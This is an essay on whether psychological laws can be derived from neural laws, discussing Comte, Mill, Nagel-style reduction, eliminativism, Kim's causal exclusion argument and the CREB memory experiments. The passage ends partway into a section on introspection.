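# Whether psychological laws can be derived from neuroscience, and the case for a separate science of mind

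## What it means to derive psychology from neuroscience

Psychology and neuroscience study the same creatures in different terms. A psychological law is a regularity stated in terms of mind or behaviour. For example, a psychologist may report that people who have often experienced two things together tend to be reminded of one by the other. A neural law is a regularity stated in terms of nerve cells, circuits or molecules. For example, a neuroscientist may report that two groups of nerve cells come to excite each other after repeated joint activity. For almost two centuries philosophers and scientists have disagreed about whether psychological laws follow from neural ones. If they do, psychology could become part of neuroscience; otherwise, a science of mind will always have its own work to do.

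The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) held that the study of thought and feeling belonged to physiology. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill replied in *A System of Logic* (1843) that people can learn the order of mental events only by studying those events. Neither man had much neuroscience to draw on. Researchers have since traced some psychological laws to cells and molecules, and engineers have built artificial neural networks whose every internal state they can read, so there is now evidence that bears on the question. Here, to derive a psychological law from neuroscience means to deduce it from neural laws plus stated premises that link neural terms to psychological ones.

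### Comte's place for the study of mind

Between 1830 and 1842 Comte published a survey of all the sciences, which Harriet Martineau condensed into English as *Positive Philosophy*. He ranked the fundamental sciences so that each rests on the simpler ones before it. Sociology comes straight after biology, and psychology does not appear. Comte treats thought and feeling as functions of the brain, in a chapter within biology.

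Comte reasoned from a general rule that an investigator can study any function through the organ that performs it or through the results it produces. For thinking, the organ is the brain, and the results are what animals and people do, including all of human history. Comte complained that the psychologists of his day looked inward instead of studying either one, and he thought it absurd to suppose that a man could watch himself think.

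Comte turned to Franz Joseph Gall, the German physician behind phrenology, for his account of the brain. Gall taught that the mind consists of many separate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. Comte adopted two of Gall's principles but not the skull-reading. He treats both as beyond dispute in *Positive Philosophy*: that people are born with their basic dispositions, and that these dispositions are many and distinct, though most real acts need several at once. Anatomically, this makes the brain a set of organs, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a single organ.

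Comte rejected much of the rest of Gall's system. Lévy-Bruhl, in *The Philosophy of Auguste Comte* (1903), says it irritated him that phrenologists kept adding faculties. Gall had 27 and his collaborator Spurzheim 35, among them an inborn aptitude for mathematics, and Comte asked why there should not be one for chemistry too. He later drew up his own table of eighteen brain functions: ten for the emotions and drives, five for the intellect and three for practical action. Bodenhafer, in *Comte and Psychology* (1923), judged the table obsolete but held that experiments had borne out its general idea, that different areas of the brain do different jobs. The collapse of phrenology does not by itself refute Comte, because his claim about where the study of mind belongs never depended on Gall's map of the brain being right.

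Comte believed that mental life has laws and that biology would not supply all of them, though readers have often taken him to deny one or the other. Lévy-Bruhl points out that when Comte wrote, "psychology" referred to the work of Victor Cousin's school, which based its philosophy on inward analysis of the self. Comte rejected the name but kept much of the subject. *De l’esprit considéré comme un os*, a French study of his lesson on the brain, goes further, noting that he used "materialism" as a term of reproach for reducing the principles of one science to those of the science below it. He expected the laws of the human intellect to come mostly from the history of human knowledge, which belongs to sociology. On this reading, he objected to a psychology separated from both the brain and history. The claim that the laws of thought can be derived from the laws of the brain is stronger than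 Comte's position, and its clearest early statement comes from his opponent.

### Laws of mind and laws of body

Mill holds that every state of mind is immediately caused by either another state of mind or a state of the body. When one state of mind produces another, he calls the regularity a law of mind. When a state of the body directly produces a state of mind, he calls it a law of body and assigns it to physiology. Everyone agrees that sensations are produced this way. When light strikes the eye, for example, something happens in the nerves and the person sees red. The open question is whether thoughts, emotions and acts of will are also directly caused by states of the body.

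Many eminent physiologists, he reports, believed that thoughts come about just as sensations do. On their theory, each brain state produces its own thought and the next brain state, but one thought never produces another. When the thought of a friend seems to call up the thought of her house, the brain state behind the first thought has actually produced the brain state behind the second.

Mill elsewhere used the example of day and night. Night always follows day, but day does not cause night. Both depend on the earth's rotation, and the sequence would stop if the earth stopped turning. If the physiologists are right, a train of thought is also a sequence in which each state follows the last without being caused by it.

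Mill called a law derivative if it follows from more general laws, and ultimate if it does not. The standard example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from the law of gravity and the laws of motion. Mill added that the general laws alone do not determine the orbits. The orbits also depend on the arrangement on which the laws act, such as the proportion between the sun's pull and each planet's original speed. If that proportion were different, the planets would follow different paths under the same law of gravity.

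Mill is inconsistent about what counts as a psychological law. He first defines a law of mind as one where a mental state really produces another, and he accepts that if the physiologists are right, there are no such laws. A page later he gives psychology the job of finding the laws, "whether ultimate or derivative", by which one mental state follows another. This wider definition is more useful because it lets people agree that a psychological law exists while they argue about what, if anything, underlies it.

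His examples are the laws of association. They presuppose a simpler law, that any state of consciousness a person has once had can return in a weaker form without its original cause. Someone who has seen a face can picture it later. Mill calls the original state an impression and the weaker copy an idea, and he gives three laws for how ideas arise:

- Similar ideas tend to excite one another.
- When a person has often had two impressions together, or one straight after the other, the return of either tends to excite the idea of the other.
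- Greater intensity in one or both impressions does the same work as greater frequency.

Under the last law, roughly, intensity can substitute for repetition. One violent bout of food poisoning may make a dish as nauseating as years of mild discomfort after eating it would. None of the three laws refers to nerves.

### The smell of coffee

Suppose a woman who has drunk coffee at breakfast for years smells coffee on a staircase one afternoon and thinks of breakfast. A neuroscientist recording from her brain finds that state A accompanies the smell, that state B comes next, and that B regularly follows A in her brain. Has the neuroscientist derived the fact that the smell of coffee makes her think of breakfast?

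No. "B follows A" contains no term for coffee or breakfast, and a deduction cannot reach a conclusion about them from premises that never mention them. The neuroscientist needs bridge principles, premises that link a psychological term to a neural one. Two will do:

1. Whenever she smells coffee, her brain is in state A.
2. Whenever her brain is in state B, she thinks of breakfast.

Now the argument runs. She smells coffee, so her brain is in A; B follows A; so she thinks of breakfast.

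The deduction works only because premise 1 goes from mind to brain and premise 2 goes from brain to mind. If premise 1 instead read "whenever her brain is in state A, she smells coffee", the deduction would fail, because she might smell coffee on another day with her brain in a different state that never leads to B. Even if every thought has some brain state behind it, the derivation also needs that state to be the same each time, or at least to belong to a set of states that all lead to B.

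Mill would call premise 2 a law of body, because it goes from a bodily state to a mental one. He thought that no amount of progress would eliminate such laws, at least for sensations. Even if a physicist found every hidden link in the chain that ends in a sensation of white, the last link would still be a law about white, which no law of motion could replace. A successful derivation might therefore show that the sequence of thoughts is derivative but leave the bridge principles unexplained.

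The neural premise also needs explaining. B follows A in this one woman's brain, but it would not in the brain of someone raised on tea and rice porridge. A neuroscientist might cite a neural law, such as that groups of cells that are often active together come to excite one another, and add that the cells involved in A and B were active together in this woman on thousands of mornings. Her history plays the same role as the sun's pull and the planet's speed in the derivation of Kepler's laws.

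All this yields only one habit of one person, whereas Mill's second law of association covers any two impressions in anybody. To derive the law, a neuroscientist has to say which brain states or processes, in general, constitute having an impression, having the idea of it later, and one idea exciting another. A dictionary that paired coffee with A, breakfast with B and so on through the language would list a great many cases but still leave out the law. The derivation must also account for the word "tends" in the law. If the woman smells coffee while she is running for a train, she may think only of the train, so a derivation concluding that the smell always makes her think of breakfast would prove something false.

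Even if completed, Gall's programme seems to provide little of what this list requires. A map that assigned each faculty to its organ would be a set of rough bridge principles. It would not include a law by which activity in one organ causes activity in another, so we could not derive any sequence of thoughts from it. Comte recognised part of this gap. He called the joint action of organs "synergy" and admitted that the study of it had not yet reached a satisfactory scientific state.

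### Three meanings of "cannot be derived"

The claim that psychological laws cannot be derived from neural laws may mean any of three things, and people who make it often shift between them.

People who say that psychological laws cannot be derived from neuroscience may mean that they cannot be derived yet. In the 1840s nobody could have said what brain state A was, or how it differed from brain state B. Mill relies on this ignorance when he writes that knowledge of mental sequences must come from observation and experiment on the mental events themselves "for a long time at least, if not always". According to *De l’esprit considéré comme un os*, Comte also described the physiology of the mental faculties as a science still entirely to be made. This version of the claim supports a separate science of mind only while the ignorance lasts. Better instruments could end it, and one good derivation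 would refute the claim for the law in question.

People who say that psychological laws cannot be derived from neuroscience may mean that they cannot be derived *in practice*. Even if a neuroscientist knew every cell and connection in a person's brain, every relevant law, and the bridge principles, deriving the psychological law might take more calculation than anyone can carry out, because a human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells. The law would follow from what the neuroscientist already knew, so more facts about the brain would not help. Faster computers would help, and so would a good approximation that let the neuroscientist ignore most of the cells. Until one of these was available, people would go on doing psychology because it would be the only feasible way to get the answer.

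Or they may mean *not in principle*, because the concepts do not match. One person thinking of breakfast may have porridge in mind and another cold rice, and perhaps the brain states of everyone thinking of breakfast share nothing that a neuroscientist could describe in neural terms. In that case nobody can write the general bridge principle, even with more data and computing power. Of the three claims, only this one would make a separate science of mind permanent whatever neuroscientists discovered. It is also the hardest to establish, because we would equally expect to have found no common neural feature so far if the truth were only "not yet".

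The dependence of mind on brain removes none of the three obstacles. Suppose that no thought occurs without a brain state, and that no thought changes unless the brain changes. The neuroscientist would still not know state A, and the calculation would be just as long. Because this dependence is a claim about each occasion on which someone thinks, it also doesn't supply a general bridge principle. Every thought of breakfast could depend on some brain state while different people's thoughts of breakfast depended on different ones.

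Psychological laws can be derived from neuroscience only if mental states depend on the brain. If thoughts sometimes arose from other thoughts without involving the brain, even complete knowledge of the neural laws would not explain those cases. But a person can accept this dependence and still deny the derivation, in any of the three senses. Mill thought it extremely probable that every mental state has a nervous state as its immediate cause, and he allowed that the laws of mind might turn out to be derivative, but he still defended a separate science of mind.

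## The case for deriving psychological laws from neural laws

Mill granted that every thought probably has an immediate cause in the nerves, yet he kept psychology as a separate science. Reductionists also start from the dependence of thought on the nerves, but they expect psychology to be reduced to neuroscience one day, much as the study of heat has been reduced to the study of molecules. To reduce a theory is to show that its laws follow from those of a more basic theory, or that the more basic theory can replace them.

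### Six levels, from particles to societies

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam sorted the things scientists study into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Anything on one level has parts on the level below. They proposed that scientists could eventually explain what happens on each level with a theory about the next level down. Psychology, as a science of whole animals, would reduce to a theory of cells, above all nerve cells.

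By their standard, a theory of nerve cells reduces a psychological theory if it explains every observation that the psychological theory explains, at least as systematically. This doesn't require defining each psychological term in neural language, because scientists can use the neural theory instead and drop the terms it lacks.

Oppenheim and Putnam argued that if psychology reduces to the behaviour of neurons, neurons to their chemistry, and chemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics in principle. They were answering critics who had objected that nobody could explain human behaviour with atomic physics, and they agreed that it would be absurd to try in one leap. They accepted that some derivations, such as deriving one person's behaviour from her elementary particles, will always be "hopelessly impractical", but denied that this makes them impossible in principle.

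Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that a reduction can be too easy. Suppose someone invents the property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explains why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. The same trick would explain why someone is thinking of breakfast, by calling a neuron "breakfasty" if it belongs to the brain of a person with that thought. To block such tricks, Oppenheim and Putnam allowed each level only the theoretical terms that scientists already use for it. They applied the same test to Mill's claim, one level up, that the laws of society derive from the laws of individual human nature, and found it vague because "human nature" could include anything a sociologist needed. Once the vocabulary is fixed, only evidence can settle whether the reduction works.

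Some of their evidence came from past successes. The best came from biology, where James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA explained how a cell copies its genetic information. The two chains separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner. For psychology, they cited Donald Hebb's theory of the brain, which offered cellular explanations of association, memory and motivation. They also cited Hudson Hoagland's work on the Weber–Fechner law, which relates the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus. They described the cellular explanations of mental phenomena as "more or less hypothetical".

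The rest of their evidence is indirect. Single cells existed before animals did, and isolated amoebae of certain slime moulds still clump together into a slug that crawls towards light. Researchers at the University of California mixed nonliving protein and nucleic acid from a virus and obtained active virus that made tobacco plants ill. If parts combine to form a whole, it is natural to expect the parts and their arrangement to account for what the whole does.

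The indirect evidence better supports the claim that minds depend on brains than the claim that psychological laws can be derived from neural laws. A biologist who could build a working brain out of cells might still not know which of its states was a thought about breakfast. Oppenheim and Putnam asked only that scientists adopt reduction as a working hypothesis. They had a good practical argument for this, since looking for reductions had stimulated a great deal of research, whereas belief in irreducibility had "yet to yield a single accepted scientific theory".

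### Connecting the vocabularies and deducing the laws

The philosopher Ernest Nagel set a stricter standard. In the model that he published in full in 1961, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, a reduction is a deduction. A scientist first connects the vocabulary of the theory to be reduced with that of the more basic theory, and then deduces the laws of the one from the laws of the other. For psychology and neuroscience the schema is

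$$T_{\text{neural}} + \text{bridge principles} \vdash T_{\text{psych}}$$

where the sign ⊢ means that whatever stands on the right follows by logic from whatever stands on the left.

To apply this to the coffee example, let $S$ stand for "she smells coffee", $K$ for "she thinks of breakfast", and $A$ and $B$ for the two brain states. A single arrow means that whenever the first occurs, so does the second (ignoring the short delay), and a double arrow means that neither occurs without the other.

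$$
\begin{aligned}
S &\leftrightarrow A && \text{(bridge principle)}\\
A &\rightarrow B && \text{(neural regularity)}\\
B &\leftrightarrow K && \text{(bridge principle)}\\
\text{so}\quad S &\rightarrow K && \text{(psychological regularity)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The double arrows are the usual way of writing Nagel's bridge principles. They are stronger than the one-way premises that this deduction needs.

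Nagel distinguished three possible bases for a bridge principle: the meanings of the words, a decision by scientists to use them in a certain way, and an empirical fact. Nobody could discover state $A$ by reflecting on the word "coffee". Deciding that "state $A$" shall mean whatever goes on in her brain when she smells coffee wouldn't help either, because that would repeat the "Tran" case. The links in the coffee case therefore have to be factual hypotheses, which somebody must test.

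The standard example of a successful reduction concerns temperature. For a thin gas, the pressure $P$, the volume $V$ and the temperature $T$ obey the law

$$PV = NkT$$

where $N$ is the number of molecules and $k$ is a fixed number. Physicists knew the relation between pressure, volume and temperature before they had a good theory of molecules. To derive it, they treat the gas as a crowd of tiny particles that bounce off the walls of their container. Each bounce pushes the wall a little. Adding up the pushes by Newton's laws of motion gives

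$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\bar{E}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average energy of motion of a molecule. This equation does not mention temperature, so it cannot yet yield the gas law. The bridge principle is

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

and substituting it into the equation before gives $PV = NkT$.

The bridge principle here is a single equation that covers every temperature the gas might have. To derive Mill's second law of association, a neuroscientist would need an equally general bridge principle. This is a demanding requirement, but the gas law shows that it can be met in at least one science.

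It also suggests an answer to Mill's worry that even a complete physics would leave a law about the sensation of white unexplained. In 1970 Nagel wrote that a bridge principle may state either an identity or a lawful connection between two different things. If the temperature of a gas is identical to the average energy of its molecules, they are one thing, and there is no law connecting them left to explain. A reductionist can hope that smelling coffee is likewise identical to being in state $A$. But the deduction works whether the bridge principle states an identity or a lawful connection, so a successful deduction alone does not show that the two are identical.

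Nagel added conditions that go beyond logic, because a clever person can find premises that entail almost anything. The bridge principles and the basic theory need good evidence of their own, and the basic theory should help scientists extend or correct their earlier laws.

### When the old law needs correcting

The deductive model has trouble with laws that need correcting. A valid deduction from true premises never has a false conclusion, so a true neuroscience could not entail a psychological law that is slightly wrong. The same problem arises in physics. Galileo held that a falling body gains speed at a constant rate. On Newton's theory, gravity pulls harder as the body gets nearer the centre of the earth, so the rate must increase slightly on the way down. Newton's theory therefore contradicts Galileo's law, yet nearly everyone counts the case as a great success for reduction.

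Clifford Hooker proposed a remedy in 1981, building on work by Kenneth Schaffner, and Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and John Bickle developed related versions. On Hooker's account the scientist does not deduce the old theory at all. She deduces a corrected image of it, which she writes entirely in the language of the basic theory, and then compares the two:

$$T_{\text{neural}} + \text{limiting conditions} \vdash T^{*}_{\text{psych}}, \qquad T^{*}_{\text{psych}} \approx T_{\text{psych}}$$

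In Galileo's case, the limiting condition is that the fall is short compared with the earth's radius. Newton's theory then entails that the acceleration is very nearly constant, which is close enough to Galileo's law to explain why the law works.

As a psychological example, suppose a neuroscientist has a theory in which repeated joint activity strengthens the connection between two groups of cells, but only up to a ceiling. The image of Mill's second law would be that repetition makes recall more likely until further repetition makes no difference. Scientists would then keep Mill's law with an amendment. If the image matched the law exactly, they would keep it unchanged. If the image hardly resembled it, they would discard the law along with the things it described, as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. In 1992 Bickle arranged reductions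 along such a range, from "smooth" cases that retain the old theory to "bumpy" ones that replace it.

Ronald Endicott objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the cases at one end of this range are not reductions, since replacing phlogiston with oxygen did not reduce phlogiston to anything, and that the smooth cases at the other end look like Nagel's model in different words. Nagel had already allowed for approximation. The objection is strong as far as bridge principles are concerned. To judge whether the image resembles Mill's law, we have to decide that a particular strengthened connection corresponds to a particular tendency to recall, and that pairing serves as a bridge principle. Hooker and his successors describe better than Nagel did how scientists arrive at the pairing, but they still need it. Their account also weakens the result, because the neuroscientist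 has derived only an image of the psychological law, and how much that tells us about the law depends on how close a resemblance we require.

### Replacing belief and desire

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that one large part of psychology may be replaced rather than derived from neural laws. This part is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. He called it "folk psychology" and held that it is an empirical theory with its own laws. One of them is roughly that if a person wants something, believes that an action will bring it about, and is able to perform the action, she will do so unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. Churchland compared such laws to the gas law, which also has exceptions, at very high pressure or density.

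If folk psychology is a theory, it can be false, and Churchland thought it probably was. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, memory retrieval or how someone catches a ball on the run. It treats learning as the handling of beliefs, but infants and animals learn without language, and the ability to handle beliefs itself has to be learned. Its scope has also shrunk, since people once explained the wind and the sea by their anger and now explain only people and the higher animals this way. Even there, Churchland saw hardly any improvement since Sophocles. His main objection was that physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together into one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no visible place.

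Some philosophers defend beliefs and desires as abstract states, defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. Churchland answered with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shine and melt easily. A determined alchemist faced with modern chemistry could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was only an abstract way of describing anything that shines, melts under heat and combines with other things like itself. This defence would have sounded reasonable while preserving a terrible theory. Churchland allowed that the mind might have an abstract organization, but argued that this is no reason to think folk psychology has described it correctly.

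The obvious reply is that folk psychology predicts behaviour very well. If a woman tells a friend that she will be outside the station at four, the friend can predict days in advance where her body will be, to within a few metres. No neuroscientist could do this from a recording of her brain. Churchland conceded that ordinary people predict one another with "a facility and success that is remarkable", but he suspected that they succeed partly because they apply the theory selectively and force their interpretations on the cases.

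That may explain why people so readily find motives after the event, but it does not explain the friend at the station, who committed herself beforehand and could easily have been wrong. Churchland's list of failures is also weaker than it looks, because most of the items are subjects that folk psychology does not cover, and a theory that leaves out sleep can still be right about appointments. He accepted that the failures do not yet show the theory to be false. The isolation of beliefs and desires from neuroscience is more worrying, but we would see the same isolation if neuroscientists had merely not found the connection yet.

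If Churchland is right, he has eliminated some of the psychological laws we might have wanted to derive from neural laws, but he has not shown that psychological laws can be derived this way. Mill's laws of association are not among those eliminated, because they do not involve beliefs or desires.

### What is left for a mental state to cause

Many philosophers would like to avoid both reduction and replacement. They hold that mental states depend on brain states, are distinct from them, and still cause behaviour, a position known as nonreductive physicalism. Jaegwon Kim argued that nobody can consistently hold all of this. Christian List and Peter Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), reconstruct his argument, which runs as follows for a woman who picks up a cup:

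1. Her intention to pick up the cup causes her arm to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some physical state, presumably a state of her brain, suffices to move her arm.
3. Her intention depends on this brain state, in the sense that there could be no difference in her intention without some physical difference.
4. Her intention and the brain state are distinct.
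5. If one state suffices for an effect, no distinct state that depends on it in this way also causes that effect.
6. So her intention does not cause her arm to move, which contradicts step 1.

Kim called step 5 the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a blunter version, that no event has more than one sufficient cause. Both are intuitive. Neurons release chemicals where they meet the muscle, the muscle contracts and the arm moves, and it is hard to see what an additional cause could do in this chain.

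Anyone who accepts the reasoning has to give up one of the premises. Giving up step 1 means that the intention has no effects, as the physiologists' theory that Mill described held of thoughts. Giving up step 2 means that some physical events lack a complete physical cause. Kim concluded that nonreductive physicalism must be rejected. A reductionist can welcome that conclusion, because if the intention is the brain state, step 4 is false and the intention causes whatever the brain state causes.

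List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle. They begin with an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at scarlet too. What made the difference was that the target was red. In general, List and Menzies say, one factor makes a difference to another if two things hold in all relevantly similar situations:

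- When the factor is present, the effect is present.
- When the factor is absent, the effect is absent.

Red passes both tests for this pigeon, and crimson fails the test of absence.

They apply the tests to experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, who recorded from single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Andersen's program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy. It used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing can produce the same average. Suppose one particular sequence realizes a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. Had that sequence not occurred, another with the same result probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached. So it is the intention that makes the difference, rather than the exact sequence.

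Kim could reply that a cause produces its effect, which he regarded as a stronger relation than a difference found by asking what would have happened otherwise. List and Menzies find production obscure. If it only means that the cause is enough for the effect, they say, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would cause him not to become pregnant, since taking it is enough to ensure that he doesn't, even though the pill is irrelevant. The example is less damaging to Kim than it seems, because the pill is not a link in any chain of events that keeps the man from becoming pregnant, whereas the neural firing is a link in the chain that moves the monkey's arm.

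On List and Menzies's account, whether a mental state or its neural realization is the cause has to be settled case by case. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, then crimson would make the difference and red would not. The answer depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. List and Menzies assume that if the target had not been crimson it would have been another red, which is a natural assumption but not a required one. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and doubts that they have refuted the exclusion principle for difference-makers.

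A reductionist can also use the monkey experiment to support reductionism. Andersen's program read the intentions from average firing rates, which are neural properties. If each intention has its own pattern of averages, the pattern passes both tests as well as the intention does. In that case, List and Menzies have shown that the exact firing sequence is too detailed to be the cause, but a reductionist can still identify the intention with the coarser pattern. Kim's argument does not specify that pattern or establish whether it would be the same in another monkey. Kim came to think that reductions might hold only within a single kind of creature.

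### Changing a molecule and measuring behaviour

In 2003 Bickle took a more direct route, which he called "ruthless" reduction. He looked at what some neuroscientists were already doing, rather than asking how they might derive an image of a psychological theory. They altered a molecule in an animal's neurons and measured how the animal's behaviour changed. When this works, he argued, the molecular pathway explains the behaviour, and the explanation is complete without psychology.

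Bickle's main case concerns consolidation, the process that turns a new, fragile memory into a lasting one. Researchers already knew that if they stopped an animal's cells from making new proteins, it could still learn and remember for a short while but did not form long-term memories. To make a protein, a cell first has to copy the relevant gene. A protein called CREB helps to start or prevent the copying of many genes, so researchers suspected that it was involved in consolidation. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) recounts how several laboratories investigated it.

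Günther Schütz, a molecular biologist, had bred mice that lacked two of the main forms of CREB. Roussoudan Bourtchouladze and colleagues, in Alcino Silva's laboratory, tested these mice on memory tasks. The mice did as well as ordinary mice at first and over short intervals, but worse over long ones. The team also examined slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Connections between neurons normally stay stronger after strong stimulation, an effect called long-term potentiation. In the mice without these forms of CREB, the early phase of this effect was normal but the late phase was weak, which matches their performance on the memory tasks.

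Cells can activate CREB in several ways. To find out which one mattered, Ted Abel and colleagues tested a pathway that runs through an enzyme called PKA. They gave mice an extra gene, active mostly in the forebrain, for the part of PKA that keeps the enzyme inactive. In brain slices from these mice, potentiation began to fade after 40 minutes and had nearly vanished by 120. The team also trained the mice to fear both a tone and the place where they had received a shock. The mice remembered the tone as well as normal mice did over both short and long intervals. They remembered the place normally over short intervals but poorly over long ones. Fear of the place depends on the hippocampus, while fear of the tone depends on the amygdala, where the team thought the added gene might be less active.

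Later experiments showed that CREB also affects which neurons take part in a particular memory. Previous recordings had suggested that learning to fear a tone engages about 25 per cent of the neurons in part of the amygdala. Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to raise the level of CREB in about 15 per cent of the neurons there. When the mouse recalled the tone, neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to show signs of recent activity. Neurons that received a defective form of CREB were only one-twelfth as likely as untreated ones to show them.

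Jin-Hee Han and colleagues then killed the neurons with extra CREB after the mice had learned to fear the tone. The fear disappeared and did not come back. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no such effect. In another experiment, Yu Zhou and colleagues used a drug to temporarily quieten the CREB-rich neurons. The mice recalled the tone less well while the drug was active, but normally without it.

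These results are impressive and go well beyond correlation, because the experimenters changed the molecule and the memory changed in a specific way. Bickle concludes that once such experiments succeed, the molecular pathway is enough to explain the behaviour, although he does not deny that neurons and circuits exist or are useful for explaining other things. William Bechtel objects that molecules explain what neurons do, neurons explain what circuits do, and only the circuits explain the behaviour. He compares Bickle with the geneticists who used to claim they had explained a trait once they had found one gene involved in it. Abel's experiment gives Bechtel some support, because the same added gene impaired long-term memory for a place but not for a tone, and no one can make sense of that difference without knowing what the hippocampus and the amygdala do.

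Another objection is that the behavioural half of the method relies on psychology. Bickle (2006) acknowledges in *Reducing mind to molecular pathways* that the experimenters track behaviour with tests that experimental psychologists widely accept as measures of memory, attention or perception. *Molecular reduction*, a critical article, also describes his method as relying on rules of behaviour that psychologists accept, and argues that his example of long-term memory cannot support his claim. Without those tests, a biologist would know that mice lacking CREB froze less often in a certain box a day after a shock, but not that their short-term memory was normal and their long-term memory poor, because psychologists drew that distinction and worked out how to test for it.

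A reductionist can accept this, because every reduction starts from a description of the thing to be reduced. Physicists measured temperature with thermometers long before they connected it with molecular motion, and this did not undermine the reduction. But the objection does show that the CREB experiments rely on bridge principles of a kind, which link a mouse's behaviour in a test to its memory, and that these principles came from psychology.

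The comparison with temperature is less favorable to Bickle in another respect. Physicists deduced the gas law, including how its quantities are related. The CREB researchers found that memory fails in certain tests when a molecule is missing, but they did not deduce from the molecular facts how fast a memory fades or how much a second shock adds to the first. They knew that a mouse's memory was of a tone because they had played the tone, and no one could have told this from the level of CREB in the mouse's neurons.

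## The case for studying mental sequences directly

The CREB researchers had to watch mice to learn what the mice remembered. Mill thought that people must likewise learn the whole order of mental events through what he called "direct study", which meant observing mental sequences and experimenting on them instead of inferring their order from physiology. Here the term also covers experiments on behaviour, such as those with the mice. Mill gave four arguments for direct study, three in 1843 and one in 1865. They differ in strength and support different readings of the claim that psychological laws cannot be derived from neural ones.

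### Experiments that need no brain science

Mill's simplest argument is that direct study works. He says that regular sequences of mental states exist and that people can find them by observation and experiment, whatever physiologists may conclude about causes.

Mill set a demanding standard for such experiments. Some earlier philosophers held that moral disapproval arises when people come to associate an action with hateful or disgusting ideas. A psychologist could survey everything that people disapprove of and look for such an association. Mill called this the Method of Agreement, and he thought it could never prove causation, however many cases the psychologist collected, because the disapproval might have come first and produced the association. The psychologist also needs what Mill called the Method of Difference, in which she takes an action that someone is indifferent to, connects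 it in his mind with hateful or disgusting ideas, and sees whether he begins to disapprove of it. Mill thought the theory very probable but admitted that nobody had done the experiments precisely enough to settle it.

She could do this experiment without knowing anything about the brain. The result would be informative even if one thought never causes another, just as people could learn that night follows day before they knew that the earth turns. But Mill's argument supports none of the three readings of "cannot be derived". It shows that psychology is possible, and leaves open whether neuroscientists could later derive everything in it. Kepler found his laws by studying the planets, and Newton's theory later explained them.

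### Nerve states that nobody could tell apart

In 1843 Mill based his case mainly on ignorance of the nervous system. He argued that since nobody could tell one thought's nervous state from another's, physiologists could trace the sequence of nervous states only by observing the sequence of thoughts those states supposedly caused. A physiologist who wanted to know whether state B followed state A in a woman's brain would have had to do psychology, by asking her what she was thinking.

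An argument from ignorance supports only the "not yet" reading, so Mill's premise does not justify his flat conclusion that the order of mental phenomena "must be studied in those phenomena". He also gave reasons to expect that the ignorance would end. He noted that physiologists of the brain were making rapid progress and that, if differences of mind were connected with visible differences in the brain, they had a fair chance of finding out how. He defended psychology partly because it was more advanced than the corresponding part of physiology, an advantage that could disappear.

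Neuroscientists have since removed some of the ignorance. Richard Andersen's group predicted from firing rates which target a monkey would reach for, and so distinguished brain states by their neural properties, which Mill had said nobody could do. Each such success weakens his argument a little. However, the researchers first had to learn which firing rates went with which target by observing monkeys as they reached.

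### Matching a mind to a brain

Mill argued in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) that no one can establish that two things correspond by observing only one of them. This argument does not depend on ignorance about the brain. For the phrenologists' match between faculties and organs to count as evidence, anatomists would have to divide the brain using anatomical evidence, psychologists would have to divide the mind using psychological evidence, and the two divisions would have to agree. Someone who derived the list of faculties from the organs would find agreement whatever the facts were. Mill thought Comte was inconsistent because he had himself asked for an analysis of the elementary faculties.

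Mill added that psychologists would have to find out how far circumstances form a person's character, since nobody supposes that the brain alone determines it. He had already argued about this with Comte, with whom he began to correspond in November 1841. Guillin (2005), in *Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill On Sexual Equality*, describes how Comte used phrenology to defend the subjection of women, while Mill emphasised the environment. If anatomists had found an average difference between men's and women's brains, they could not have told from the anatomy whether it affected the intellect, or whether schooling explained any difference in what men and women achieved.

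A recent dispute over "mirror neurons" raises the same problem. These cells, first found in monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs a particular action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands what the other intends. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that the experimenters recorded the monkey's neural activity but assumed that it understood the action, without testing this separately. Krakauer and colleagues add that studies of patients do not support the proposed role of mirror neurons in understanding actions.

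Progress in neuroscience does not weaken Mill's point about matching, because every new bridge principle needs psychological evidence. But the point shows only that psychological laws cannot be derived from neural laws alone. Reductionists who follow Nagel already accept this, because their premises include bridge principles. Mill's point also does not imply that psychologists must discover every law themselves. Once researchers had matched enough mental states to brain states, a neuroscientist might work out a sequence of brain states and use it to predict a psychological law that nobody had noticed.

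### Whether a mind can observe itself

Mill's argument about matching depends on people being able to observe their mental states. According to Mill, Comte thought that people could learn very little about their feelings by observing themselves, and nothing about their reasoning. He held that a person cannot observe herself reasoning, and that if she could, the attention would stop the reasoning.

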